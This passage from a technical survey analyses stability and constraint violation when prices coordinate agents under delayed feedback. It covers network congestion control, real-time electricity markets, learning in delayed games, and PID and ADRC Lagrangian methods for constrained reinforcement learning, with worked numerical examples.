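If both delays are 1, the left-hand side is 2 and the system is unstable. If they are 0.5 and 1.5, it is 1.41 and the system is stable, although the average delay is the same. If one agent has no delay, the system is stable however long the other's delay is. Corrections that arrive at different times accumulate less, and the quicker agent steadies the price.

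Abuthahir and Raina also give a simpler, more conservative rule for senders with different delays. The gain times the average round-trip time, weighted by each sender's traffic, should be below 1. A link could apply this rule without data on how the delays are distributed.

### What happens past the critical delay

At the critical delay, the loop loses stability through a Hopf bifurcation, in which a steady state gives way to a repeating cycle. Ding and colleagues prove that this happens as the delay passes π/(2g). They vary the delay instead of the gain because delay may depend on network congestion. A loop that is stable on a quiet network may therefore start to oscillate when traffic builds up and the price matters most.

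Cycles can start in two ways as the delay or gain passes its critical value. In a supercritical bifurcation, a small stable cycle appears and grows gradually. In a subcritical bifurcation, the system jumps to a large cycle or diverges. In the subcritical case, a large enough disturbance can also set off large swings slightly below the critical value, and tests with small disturbances don't reveal this risk.

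Abuthahir and Raina compare three kinds of sender. The first has utility log x and demands 1/p at a price of p. The second resembles a sender using TCP, the Internet's standard transport protocol, and its demand falls with the square root of the price. The third's demand falls exponentially. For the first two, the price rule changes the price in proportion to its current level, at a speed κ, and the exact stability condition is

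κCτ/α < π/2,

where α is 1 for the logarithmic sender and 2 for the TCP-like one. With the same κ and capacity, the TCP-like sender can tolerate twice the delay, because its demand responds half as strongly in percentage terms. Past the limit, however, its cycles are twice as large relative to the price.

Earlier work that Abuthahir and Raina cite found that the bifurcation is always supercritical for all three when all the senders have the same delay. The cycles still grow quickly just past the limit, because their size increases with the square root of the distance past it. With logarithmic utility, the approximate formula from that work gives a price swing of about 29% either way when the gain is 1% above the critical value.

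With two different delays, the bifurcation stayed supercritical for logarithmic senders at every delay ratio Abuthahir and Raina calculated. For the other senders, it could be supercritical or subcritical in numerical tests. TCP-like senders with delays of 3.2 and 20 entered a stable cycle that grew gradually, but with delays of 3.7 and 10 they jumped to a large cycle. With exponential demand and delays of 5 and 40, the price eventually grew without bound. Abuthahir and Raina conclude that logarithmic utilities are safer because an operator who slightly exceeds the stability limit gets only a small cycle.

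The oscillation in the running example does not set in gradually as the delay increases either. Demand is exactly linear at prices between 0 and 4, so once the delay passes the critical value, the swings grow until the price reaches 0 or 4.

### Price curves that are stable at any delay

Some systems remain stable however long the delay is. In *Nonlinear Instabilities in Computer Network Dynamics*, Ranjan (2003) analyses network senders using a simpler map of how the system changes from one delay period to the next. Ranjan uses a property of this map to prove stability at every delay in some cases and to limit the size of the oscillations in others. The senders' utility functions and the price functions determine which case applies.

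The running example shows why both matter. Suppose the price-setter does not accumulate past excess use but charges a price that depends directly on the latest usage figure:

λ = 2 + σ(total use − 6).

If use is 1 unit too high, the price rises by σ, and the agents eventually cut back by 2σ. When the delay is very long, they finish cutting back before the next price reaches them. The error therefore shrinks from one delay period to the next only if 2σ is below 1. For gradient learners with curvature 1, a slope σ of at most 0.5 is enough to keep the system stable at any delay.

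Such a gentle curve enforces the limit poorly. In the earlier example with an instant price, a slope of 1 left total use at 6.67 after agent 1's demand rose. A slope of 0.5 would leave it at 7, one unit above capacity. An accumulating price avoids this excess, but at any fixed gain it becomes unstable once the delay is long enough. A price-setter who cannot adjust the gain to the delay must therefore choose between exact enforcement and stability at any delay.

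*Global Stability Analysis for an Internet Congestion Control Model* (Rezaie, Jahed Motlagh and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the effect of the price curve with one sender on one link. The price is the ratio of traffic to capacity, raised to a power b, and the round trip takes 3 seconds. The sender's rate oscillates at b = 0.8 and settles at b = 0.2. Capacity also varies with traffic in this model, so the example does not isolate the effect of delay.

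Zhang, Kang and Loguinov (2007), in *Delay-Independent Stability and Performance of Distributed Congestion Control*, identify a class of single-link methods that are stable under any delays, including delays that differ by sender and direction. Their stability condition concerns the Jacobian, the matrix of the system's reactions to small changes, and does not involve the delays.

Many of these results apply only near equilibrium. In *Global Stability of Internet Congestion Controllers with Heterogeneous Delays*, Ying, Dullerud and Srikant give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point in a general network with unequal delays. The condition depends on how the senders raise and lower their rates and on the links' price functions.

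### Real-time electricity prices

Retail electricity customers have traditionally paid nearly constant rates, while wholesale prices change every few minutes. Economists have long argued for passing the wholesale price on to customers so that they use less when power is expensive to produce. In *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011), Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter point out that this creates a feedback loop in which the wholesale price affects consumption, which affects the next wholesale price.

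The delay arises because consumers do not tell the grid operator in advance how they will respond to a price, so the operator must forecast demand before each interval. The simplest forecast is that demand will be the same as in the last interval, and the operator then sets the price to the marginal cost of supplying that amount. Each price therefore depends on how consumers responded to the previous one.

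Supply is flexible here, unlike in the running example. Suppose the suppliers in that example instead offered 6 units at a price of 2, and 3 more units for each increase of 1 in the price. The agents use 2 fewer units for each such increase, so a price error of 1 becomes an error of −2/3 in the next interval, and the price settles. If suppliers offered only 1.5 more units for each increase, the next error would be −4/3 and the swings would grow. Fixed capacity is the extreme case, where supply does not respond to price at all, so the price-setter has to move the price in limited steps.

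Roozbehani and colleagues express the condition in terms of elasticities, the percentage changes in demand and supply for a 1% change in price. The market is stable if the ratio of consumers' elasticity to producers' elasticity is below 1 at every price. Therefore, anything that makes consumers more responsive to price, such as storage or automated appliances, brings the market closer to instability.

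The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Roozbehani and colleagues also use generalised elasticities, which weight prices and quantities differently, and a ratio below 1 for any one of these also guarantees stability. In one of their examples, the ordinary ratio reaches 2, but the market is stable because enough consumption does not respond to the price. In simulations, the same market fails to settle when this inelastic demand is below a certain level.

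Even a stable market can amplify random changes in demand. The upper bound on supply volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the maximum elasticity ratio. It is five times as high at θ = 0.9 as at θ = 0.5, although actual volatility may be well below the bound.

Better forecasts based on past demand improve stability only to a limited extent. In simulations that forecast demand as a weighted sum of recent values, Roozbehani and colleagues could not stabilise markets from every starting point once the ratio exceeded 1.05, though they could stabilise markets that started near equilibrium up to a ratio of about 3. They expect little destabilisation if only a small share of consumers pays real-time prices, because everyone else's demand doesn't respond to those prices. A successful pilot scheme is therefore weak evidence that a full rollout would be stable.

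These consumers react only to the current price. In practice, people can postpone a load of washing when electricity is expensive. *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models* (Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues, 2016) models consumers with a backlog of postponed consumption, which becomes increasingly unpleasant as it grows. If these consumers expect the next price to equal the current one, their consumption depends on how the price has changed since the last interval.

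With quadratic costs, the market is stable if and only if the marginal cost of production is less than half the marginal disutility of the backlog. Prices settle when the ratio is 0.48 but oscillate more and more widely when it is 0.51. The threshold is a half rather than 1 because consumers react to price changes. If the price alternates between 1 above and 1 below equilibrium, each change is 2, so consumers react twice as strongly as they would to the price's distance from equilibrium.

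Penalising consumers for deviating from their planned demand makes them less willing to shift consumption, which widens the stable range. In the case with a ratio of 0.51, even a small penalty was enough to stabilise prices, and they also settled faster. However, the penalty discourages the shifts in demand that real-time pricing is meant to produce.

The consumers' expectations also become wrong once prices oscillate. When the price is high, they should expect a low price next and postpone more consumption than they do, and when it is low, they should bring consumption forward. Consumers who learned this pattern would react even more strongly to each price, so learning to predict the oscillation could make it worse in this market.

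## Learning algorithms that correct for delayed feedback

A price-setter can cope with delay by moving the price more slowly. The learners may also be able to reduce some of the harm from delay by estimating the information that has not reached them yet. The optimistic steps described earlier do this for a single round, because each side assumes that the latest change will continue.

### Why one step of prediction is not enough

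In the linear example, agent 2's use and the price circle around an equilibrium of 2 units and a price of 4. Suppose that both sides now receive their information m rounds late, and that each extrapolates the latest change it knows about n times. Agent 2 then responds to the price

λ_{t−m} + n(λ_{t−m} − λ_{t−m−1}).

Plain gradient steps correspond to n = 0 and ordinary optimism to n = 1. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, analyse this process in Matching Pennies without limits on the players' choices. The linear example follows the same equations until use or the price reaches a limit. With a small step size h, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about

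e^{(m − n + ½)h²}.

Delay pushes the path outwards, and prediction pulls it inwards. The ½ in the exponent comes from taking straight steps along a curve. Without delay, ordinary optimism gives an exponent of −½h² per round, so the path spirals in. A delay of one round changes the exponent to +½h², so the path spirals out at the same rate as plain gradient steps without delay. At h = 0.1, a starting distance of 1 grows to about 1.7 in 100 rounds with the delay and shrinks to 0.61 without it.

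Delay also increases regret. Without delay, ordinary optimistic learners, which predict the next round's feedback, keep their combined regret below a constant however long they play. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in this game any delay raises combined regret over T rounds to at least order √T, which is no better than the guarantee for learners that make no predictions.

### One prediction for every missing payoff

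Their remedy is to raise n. Each player keeps a running total of the payoffs it has observed, adds the newest one n more times, and chooses the strategy that does best against this total, subject to a regulariser as in mirror descent. When the player chooses, the total is missing the m payoffs that are late and the one that the choice is about to earn. Setting n = m + 1 uses the newest known payoff in place of each missing one. If the delay is four rounds and the two newest known prices are 3.9 and then 4.0, agent 2 responds to a price of 4.0 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.5.

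With a delay of m rounds, n = m + 1 and a small enough step, the players' combined regret stays below a constant of order m², even in games that are not zero-sum. The players' current strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in polymatrix zero-sum games, where each player's payoff is a sum of zero-sum games against individual opponents. The stand-ins are between 1 and m + 1 rounds out of date, and their ages sum to (m + 1)(m + 2)/2. In the regret theorem, the step size is divided by this sum and the regret bound is multiplied by it, so the bound grows by a factor of 15 for a delay of 4 rounds and 66 for a delay of 10.

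Fujimoto and colleagues tested the threshold in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, a delay of 4 rounds and a step size of 0.1. Play moved away from equilibrium with weights of 3 and 4 but converged with weights of 5 and 6, faster with 6. The step size was nearly 30 times the largest that their convergence theorem permits, so the theorem's limit is very conservative here. But a large weight does not work for every step size. In Matching Pennies with a step size of 0.01 and a delay of 30 rounds, regret still grew like √T at a weight of 35.

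### Predicting further ahead

The faster convergence at a weight of 6 suggested that learners should predict more than the delay requires. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2026), in *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction*, proved that this helps in a narrower class of games. In these games, payoffs are bilinear, choices have no upper or lower limits, both players have the same number of variables, the payoff matrix is invertible, and the delay is fixed and known.

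The linear example shows the effect. The table assumes a delay of 4 rounds on both sides and h = 0.05.

| Weight n | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles in about 85 rounds |
| 4 | Doubles in about 440 rounds |
| 5 | Halves in about 660 rounds |
| 7 | Halves in about 100 rounds |

A weight of 7 also tolerates larger steps, up to about 0.11 compared with 0.09 for a weight of 5.

Fujimoto and colleagues compare weights of m + 1 and 3m/2 + 1, both of which make the distance shrink exponentially. The guaranteed time to halve it grows like m⁵ with the smaller weight and like m² log m with the larger. In experiments with delays of up to 80 rounds, the time grew only like m³ and m, respectively. They have not explained this difference.

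### Delays that vary and are unknown

Real delays are rarely constant. For the weighted method, Fujimoto and colleagues suggest choosing n above the longest possible delay and always using information that is n − 1 rounds old, so that every agent behaves as if all delays were the longest one.

Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, avoid this with a different algorithm. Ordinary mirror descent keeps each new choice close to the previous one, which limits how wrong a prediction based on recent payoffs can be. Under delay, the newest information may concern a choice made many rounds ago, so staying close to the previous choice no longer limits that error. Their method keeps the new choice close to several past choices, including those whose feedback has just arrived, and adjusts the weight on each as delays occur.

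The method needs no advance knowledge of the delays, which can vary arbitrarily, but it does need bounded sets of choices and known bounds on the slopes of the payoffs and on how quickly those slopes change. If both players in a zero-sum game use it over T rounds, their combined regret is of order σ + 1, where σ is the largest number of rounds awaiting feedback at once. With a fixed delay of m rounds, σ equals m, so this improves on the earlier m² bound. Esposito and colleagues report that Zhuang, Tsuchiya and Ito have proved that no method can improve on this linear dependence on the delay. The distance of average play from equilibrium, measured by what either player could gain by deviating, shrinks like (σ + 1)/T.

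Both players must receive the feedback for a given round at the same time. If they don't, they can tell each other which rounds they have feedback for and wait to use each round's feedback until both have theirs. With many agents, this would make everyone wait for the agent whose feedback arrives last.

### From games to shadow prices

The Lagrangian L turns the price problem into a zero-sum game in which the agents together try to raise L and the price-setter tries to lower it. An agent that sees only its own utility and payments learns as it would from L, because its choice cannot affect the missing terms. Whether a theorem about games with delayed feedback applies then depends on the theorem's other assumptions.

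| Result | Agents | Price | Delay | If the price-setter uses another rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025 | Choose probabilities over a finite list of quantities | Probabilities over a finite list | Fixed and known | No guarantee |
| Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026 | Linear utilities, no floor or cap, as many choices as prices | No floor or cap | Fixed and known | No guarantee |
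| Esposito and colleagues | Concave utilities with smoothly changing slopes, capped use | Capped | Any, unknown, the same for everyone | Agents' regret of order √(T + total delay) |

The 2025 convergence result covers the earlier case where agent 2 buys 0 or 4 units and the price is 3 or 5. The probabilities cycled forever without prediction, but with n = m + 1 they converge to one half each, even under delay. Agent 2's purchases still jump between 0 and 4 units. The theorem also assumes that each side learns the other's probabilities, whereas a price-setter would normally see only what agent 2 bought.

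The 2026 convergence rates apply to the linear example near equilibrium when one agent adjusts to one price. If two agents adjust to the same price, there are two choices but only one price, so the payoff matrix is not square and the theorem does not apply. The method may still work, since it converged in Matching Pennies, whose matrix is not invertible.

For concave utilities, the result of Esposito and colleagues is the most useful, but their theorem requires a cap on the price, and the ordinary price rule has none. Adding a cap above the equilibrium price leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Slater's condition gives a safe value for the cap, which was 5.33 in the linear example, so a cap of 6 would be enough. Their N-player version then covers any number of agents and a price-setter, with combined regret of order N²(σ + 1). Combined regret cannot be negative in the Lagrangian game, so each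 player's regret is also bounded, at order N(σ + 1).

When the agents' utilities are μ-strongly concave, the combined regret is at least μ/2 times the sum, over all rounds, of the squared distance between the agents' use and its equilibrium value. If the regret stays below a constant, so does this sum, and the agents' current use must converge to equilibrium. With linear utilities, only the averages converge.

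The bounds are loose. In the original example with a delay of 4 rounds, use capped at 6 and 4 units, and the price capped at 6, they guarantee an average excess below 0.1 units only after about 7,300 rounds.

If a price-setter is unwilling to change its rule, the agents' regret grows like √(T + total delay), so their average regret still vanishes when the delays are bounded. Esposito and colleagues cite a result by Quanrud and Khashabi that gradient descent on delayed information has regret of the same order, and the ordinary price rule with a cap is such a method. With suitable step sizes, the earlier proof for no-regret learners then applies, and average behaviour approaches the optimum.

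Current behaviour is harder to control when only one side predicts. In the linear example with small steps, the path shrinks if the sum of the two sides' weights exceeds the sum of their delays by more than 1. If both delays are 4 rounds and the price-setter does not predict, agent 2 needs a weight of at least 10. The price-setter could instead do all the predicting and leave the agents' learning rule unchanged, but no general theorem covers either arrangement.

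### Regularised learning and passivity

Learners can also become less sensitive to delayed information. *Learning with Delayed Payoffs in Population Games using Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization* (Park and Leonard, 2023) studies large populations whose members occasionally revise their choices. Under the standard logit rule, the probability of switching to an option is proportional to e^{payoff/η}, so a larger η makes choices more random. In a road congestion game with payoffs delayed by one unit of time, the population oscillated at η = 0.1 and settled at η = 4.5, but away from the Nash equilibrium.

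Their analysis uses passivity, a concept from control theory that tracks energy passing between connected systems. Let ẋ be the rate at which behaviour changes and ṗ the rate at which payoffs change. A learning rule has a surplus s if, over any period,

∫ ẋ·ṗ dt ≥ s ∫ |ẋ|² dt − a fixed amount.

The process that produces the payoffs has a deficit d if

∫ ẋ·ṗ dt ≤ d ∫ |ẋ|² dt + a fixed amount.

If s is larger than d, the two inequalities put a limit on ∫ |ẋ|² dt, so behaviour cannot keep oscillating.

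For the logit rule, the surplus is η. Park and Leonard show that when payoffs depend directly on past behaviour and the delay is fixed, the deficit is at most the largest rate at which payoffs respond to behaviour, however long the delay. This rate is about 4.2 in the congestion game, which explains why 4.5 was enough. The deficit is larger when the delay can shrink over time.

Park and Leonard remove the error that randomness causes by penalising departures from a reference distribution θ. The probability of choosing option i becomes proportional to θᵢ e^{payoff/η}, and an algorithm repeatedly updates θ. The learners can then keep η large without the permanent bias it would otherwise cause. Park and Leonard prove convergence to the Nash equilibrium in a class of games, including some with delays, whose payoffs satisfy a weak form of monotonicity.

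Their theorem does not cover an accumulating shadow price, because it assumes that payoffs settle whenever behaviour does. A shadow price keeps rising for as long as use stays above the limit, even if use is constant. But the same energy calculation works. Gradient learners whose marginal utility falls by at least μ per unit have a surplus of μ. If the price stays positive, an accumulating price with total delay τ and n agents has a deficit of at most n k_λ τ. The system therefore settles if

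n k_λ τ < μ.

For identical agents, this is the previous section's rule that the gain times the delay should stay below 1. The passivity argument extends the rule to agents that differ in curvature and learning speed.

Linear utilities provide no surplus, but adding a penalty of ρ(x − θ)²/2 for departing from a reference quantity θ creates one. If agent 2 uses ρ = 1 and a reference of 3 units, it settles at 2 units and the price settles at 5. Moving the reference to 2 brings the price back to 4. To be safe by this rule, ρ must exceed k_λ τ, so a longer delay τ requires a stronger penalty.

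### Noise and speed

Prediction makes learners more sensitive to observation errors. With weight n, the newest observation counts n + 1 times until the next one arrives. At h = 0.05 and a weight of 7, misreading the price by 0.5 moves agent 2's use by 0.2 units, compared with 0.025 without prediction. The three convergence and regret theorems for delayed games assume exact feedback, so they do not establish the best weight for noisy observations. Some prediction may still be better than none, because the effects of noise accumulate without damping.

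Regularised learners react less to errors but also less to genuine price changes. When the price changes by 1, agent 2 eventually changes its use by 1 unit if ρ = 1, but by only 0.1 units if ρ = 10. With the larger ρ, the price must therefore move ten times as far to produce the same correction.

Another option is to run m + 1 copies of an ordinary optimistic learner in rotation, so that each copy receives its feedback before its next turn. This restores the guarantees for undelayed learning without giving any observation extra weight. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that memory use grows with the delay. Each copy also learns only once every m + 1 rounds. In a price system with a delay of 4 rounds, the price-setter would have to maintain five separate prices and correct all of them after a change in capacity.

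None of this may be necessary when utilities are curved and the price moves slowly enough for the delay.

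## Constraint violation before the price settles

Even when the price is certain to settle, the agents may exceed the limit for a long time first. The price rule determines how much this overuse will exceed any under-use, regardless of what the agents do.

### Net excess use

While the price stays positive, each update changes it by η times that round's excess use. Adding up T updates from a starting price λ₀ gives

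Σ (total use − C) = (λ_T − λ₀)/η.

If the price reaches zero, the floor keeps it above the value the rule would otherwise give, so the sum is at most the right-hand side. An earlier section used this inequality to bound the average excess of agents with linear utilities. The derivation assumes nothing about the agents, who may respond optimally, learn slowly or act at random. It also allows for delay, if the sum covers the usage figures that have reached the price-setter.

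In the running example, the price has to rise from 0 to 2, so the agents exceed the capacity by a net 20 units at η = 0.1 and by 5 units at η = 0.4. Any later rise in the equilibrium price has a similar effect. If agent 1's utility changes from 6x₁ − x₁²/2 to 8x₁ − x₁²/2, the equilibrium price rises to 3, and at η = 0.1 the agents exceed the capacity by another 10 units while the price adjusts.

A larger step reduces the net excess, but past a certain point it increases the overuse. The table shows this for optimal responders and a starting price of 0.

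| Step η | Overuse | Under-use | Net excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| 1.1, first 100 rounds | 200 | 220 | −20 |

Up to η = 0.5, the price approaches equilibrium from below and all the excess is overuse. Between 0.5 and 1, the price overshoots and total overuse is 1/(η(1 − η)), which grows without bound as η approaches 1. At η = 1.1, the agents exceed capacity by 4 units every other round forever, even though the net excess is negative.

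Slow learning has a similar effect. If two gradient learners and the price all adjust at speed 1 in continuous time, the price overshoots. As a result, the agents overuse the resource by 3.96 units in total and later leave 1.96 units unused, for a net excess of 2 units.

### Violation with and without cancellation

Research on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) measures violation in two ways. Suppose an agent runs policy k in episode k, with expected cost J_k and budget b. Over K episodes,

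weak violation = Σ (J_k − b),

strong violation = Σ max(0, J_k − b).

Weak violation lets an episode below the limit cancel one above it. For the agents with lumpy choices, whose total use alternated between 8 and 4 units, weak violation after 1,000 rounds is zero and strong violation is 1,000 units. Some articles call these soft and hard violation. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), which uses these terms, notes that hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when soft violation is zero.

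Both measures use expected cost. The agent with two actions and a budget of one half has no strong violation if it uses the resource with probability 0.5, although many individual episodes will exceed the budget by chance.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analysed four algorithms for agents that start without knowing the costs, rewards or transition probabilities. Two use no price and solve a linear program in every episode for the best occupancy measure that the data so far allow. Their strong violation grows at most like √K. The other two use prices and need less computation, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only their weak violation. They left open whether price-based methods could do better.

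*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) proves a strong bound of order √K for an augmented Lagrangian method that requires heavy computation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient method that adds an entropy bonus for the agent and slightly decays the price. Its strong violation is at most of order K^0.93, so the average violation vanishes, but cutting the bound on that average tenfold takes about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes.

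In the paper's simulations, which used hand-picked settings instead of the theorem's, the method did much better than this bound. The test problem had five states, five actions and a constraint that conflicted with the reward. The ordinary price method kept breaking the constraint throughout the run, while the new method's oscillations died away. However, the ordinary method looked better when measured by weak violation.

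*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reached order √K efficiently by giving up gradual price changes. The price is zero when an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the budget, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the episode length. The algorithm needs to know ρ, the largest margin by which some policy can stay below every limit. The high price is large enough that no policy gains by breaking the constraint. The net-excess formula does not apply because this price does not accumulate past excess.

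A bound on strong violation also limits the number of bad episodes. If strong violation is at most V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. Those episodes can occur at any point in the run, so the last policy may still exceed the budget by that much. Strong regret sums lost reward in the same way, without letting better episodes cancel worse ones. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that a slowly growing bound on strong regret gives a guarantee for a policy drawn at random from the whole run, but not directly for the final one.

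### PID control of the price

The ordinary price rule is what control engineers call integral control, which sets its output in proportion to the accumulated error. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel use this to explain why the price lags cost by a quarter of a cycle, the 90-degree phase lag described earlier.

Their remedy is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. If Δ is the latest excess cost and I the accumulated excess, which cannot fall below zero, the price is

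λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D × latest rise in cost).

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains, and K_I has the same role as η. The proportional term raises the price as soon as cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as cost falls below the limit. The derivative term raises the price when cost is rising, even if cost is still within the limit. It does not respond to falls in cost, so it never encourages the agent to use more.

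For a limit on total use, the proportional term is the surcharge from the augmented Lagrangian, with K_P in place of ρ. It raises the damping ratio in the same way but does not change the net excess. Once the system is at rest, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the integral term alone must equal the equilibrium price λ*. Starting from I = 0, the accumulated excess must therefore still reach λ*/K_I. In the example with two gradient learners at equal speeds, K_P = 0.92 cuts total overuse from 3.96 units to 2.02, but the net excess remains 2.

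Stooke and colleagues tested PID control in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged walker with 12 joints. Both PID control and the baseline, integral control alone, were used with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Cost limits in the four main tasks ranged from 25 to 200 per episode of 1,000 steps.

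With integral control alone, costs overshot or oscillated in most of the Safety Gym tasks. In one walking task, adding a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 reduced most of the oscillations to noise level when the integral gain, K_I, was above 0.0001. Across the four main tasks, proportional control reduced strong violation when K_I was below 0.1. In a test with a limit of 200, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

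Raising K_I alone also made the oscillations smaller and faster, but at K_I = 0.1 the price jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The linear example suggests that the oscillations shrank because, when the price moves faster relative to the agents, their use swings less for the same swing in price. In the simulations by Müller and colleagues, by contrast, larger steps changed only the frequency of the oscillations. Their policy and price share one step size, so increasing it leaves the ratio of their speeds unchanged.

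PID control has three gains to tune instead of one, which *CSPO* (2026) names as the method's drawback. It also scored lower than optimistic steps in the ReLOAD experiments described earlier.

The integral term causes a further problem when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, because the accumulated excess grows very quickly. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the sum with a weighted average of past excesses. As the formula is written, this average fades to zero once the excess does, so the price can stay positive only if some overuse persists. In the running example with K_P + K_I = 1, total use would settle at 7.33 instead of 6. The paper's pseudocode differs from the formula and never lets the average fall, so the price can stay too high.

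### Disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer controller based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The method treats everything that moves the agent's cost, apart from the price, as a single disturbance. An observer estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the controller adjusts the price to cancel it.

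The controller also eases the limit in. Its target starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly towards the true limit, without overshooting. If cost starts at J₀ and is not yet changing, the target at time t is

limit + (J₀ − limit)(1 + ct)e^{−ct},

where c is the tightening speed.

Once the target is constant, the rule reduces to PID control with gains calculated from the observer's speed and two other constants, so the moving target is what distinguishes it from a well-tuned PID controller. The moving target is designed to permit early overuse, because abrupt enforcement can cause large price changes, overshoot and repeated violations. In the running example, where use starts 4 units above capacity, the target permits 8/c units of overuse in total.

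The experiments give some support to this argument. In a simulated driving task trained with PPO, the agent exceeded the limit for 79% of training with PID control and 33% with the full method. Removing the moving target from the full method raised its figure to 65%, and removing the observer raised it to 54%. Tightening the limit more slowly also tended to help, with violations in 34% of training at c = 0.05 and 63% at c = 0.25.

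The share of training spent in violation varied widely across learning algorithms and tasks. The table shows the lowest and highest of the eight ADRC results in the main comparison.

| Learning algorithm and task | Integral control | PID control | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

Tuning matters in Zhang and colleagues' method. Changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the share of training spent over the limit from 20%, the lowest in these runs, to 70%. They describe the method as robust because every setting they tried beat PID control.

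### Other ways to reduce overuse

A price-setter can also reduce overuse without a new controller. The table shows four remedies applied to the running example with optimal responders and η = 0.1. The starting price is 0 unless a remedy changes it.

| Remedy | Total overuse | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Nothing | None beyond the overuse |
| Starting price of 1.5 | 5 | A rough estimate of the equilibrium price | Unused capacity if the estimate is too high |
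| Forecast that sets the price at 1.9 | 1 | A model of how total use responds to the price | Data, and updates when the agents change |
| Limit tightened to 5.5 | 15.1 | A choice of margin | 1.06 units of utility per round |
| Hard cap of 6 | 0 | Power to refuse use | 20 units of refused requests |

A price-setter with no good estimate of the equilibrium price can start from an upper bound on it. In the example, Slater's condition gives a bound of 22/6, or about 3.67. The price then falls to 2 without any overuse, but the agents leave 16.7 units unused on the way. In reinforcement learning, the right starting price also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the equilibrium price by ten. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, which makes 1 a natural starting price.

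Learners can exceed the limit even if the starting price is exactly right. Suppose the two gradient learners have adapted to a free resource when the price-setter introduces a price of 2. If both sides adjust at speed 1, the agents overuse the resource by about 2.6 units and then leave the same amount unused, so the net excess is zero.

A good starting price helps only once, but a forecast can reset the price whenever conditions change, so the price rule has to correct only the forecast's error. Learned models of how agents respond to prices, like the one in Amazon's warehouse study, provide such forecasts.

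Tightening the target to 5.5 leaves half a unit unused in every round at equilibrium. In the weak measure, this offsets all the early overuse after about 45 rounds, but strong violation falls by only a quarter. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves bounds for a tightened limit using the weak measure, so its bounds allow later underuse to offset earlier overuse.

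Müller and colleagues use a margin to make most episodes strictly safe. With a strong bound of order √K, both the margin and the share of unsafe episodes can shrink like K^(−1/4), and a shrinking margin avoids a permanent loss of utility. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) combines decaying margins with a regularised price method to keep strong violation almost constant as the number of episodes grows.

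A hard cap prevents overuse, but the price must respond to what the agents request. If the price-setter counted only the use it allowed, it would count exactly 6 units at a price of 0 and never raise the price. When the price follows requests, the net-excess formula counts the requests above capacity. Until the price has risen, some other rule has to divide the resource. Cutting all requests in proportion would give the agents 3.6 and 2.4 units in the first round, for a total utility of 21.84 instead of 22.

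A reinforcement learning agent cannot cap its expected cost so directly, because it does not know what a new policy will cost. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent cannot explore an unknown CMDP without any violation unless further assumptions hold. The usual assumption is that the agent already has a safe policy to fall back on.

In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), the agent uses such a fallback policy until it has enough data about that policy. It then chooses only policies that meet the limit even under a pessimistic estimate. With high probability, no episode breaks the limit in expectation, and the number of episodes that use the fallback grows only logarithmically.

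*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) achieves the same kind of safety by mixing a safe policy with a new one. If the safe policy has cost β, the new policy's cost could be as high as w, and the limit is α, the agent uses the safe policy with probability (w − α)/(w − β). For the agent with two actions, waiting has cost 0, an untested policy could have cost 1, and the limit is 0.5, so the agent must start by waiting half the time. As the agent learns more about the new policy's cost, w falls and the agent can use the new policy more often.

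## Agents that anticipate their effect on the price

So far, every agent has treated the price as given. A large agent has a reason not to, because its own demand raises the price. If it uses less, it gives up some units but pays less for each unit it still uses.

### One agent that holds back

Suppose agent 1 in the running example knows how the price rule works and how agent 2 responds, while agent 2 remains price-taking. If agent 1 uses x units, the price moves until agent 2 takes the other 6 − x. That happens when the price equals agent 2's marginal utility, 4 − (6 − x), so the price settles at x − 2. Agent 1's utility minus its payment is then

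6x − x²/2 − (x − 2)x = 8x − 1.5x²,

which is largest at x = 8/3, or about 2.67 units.

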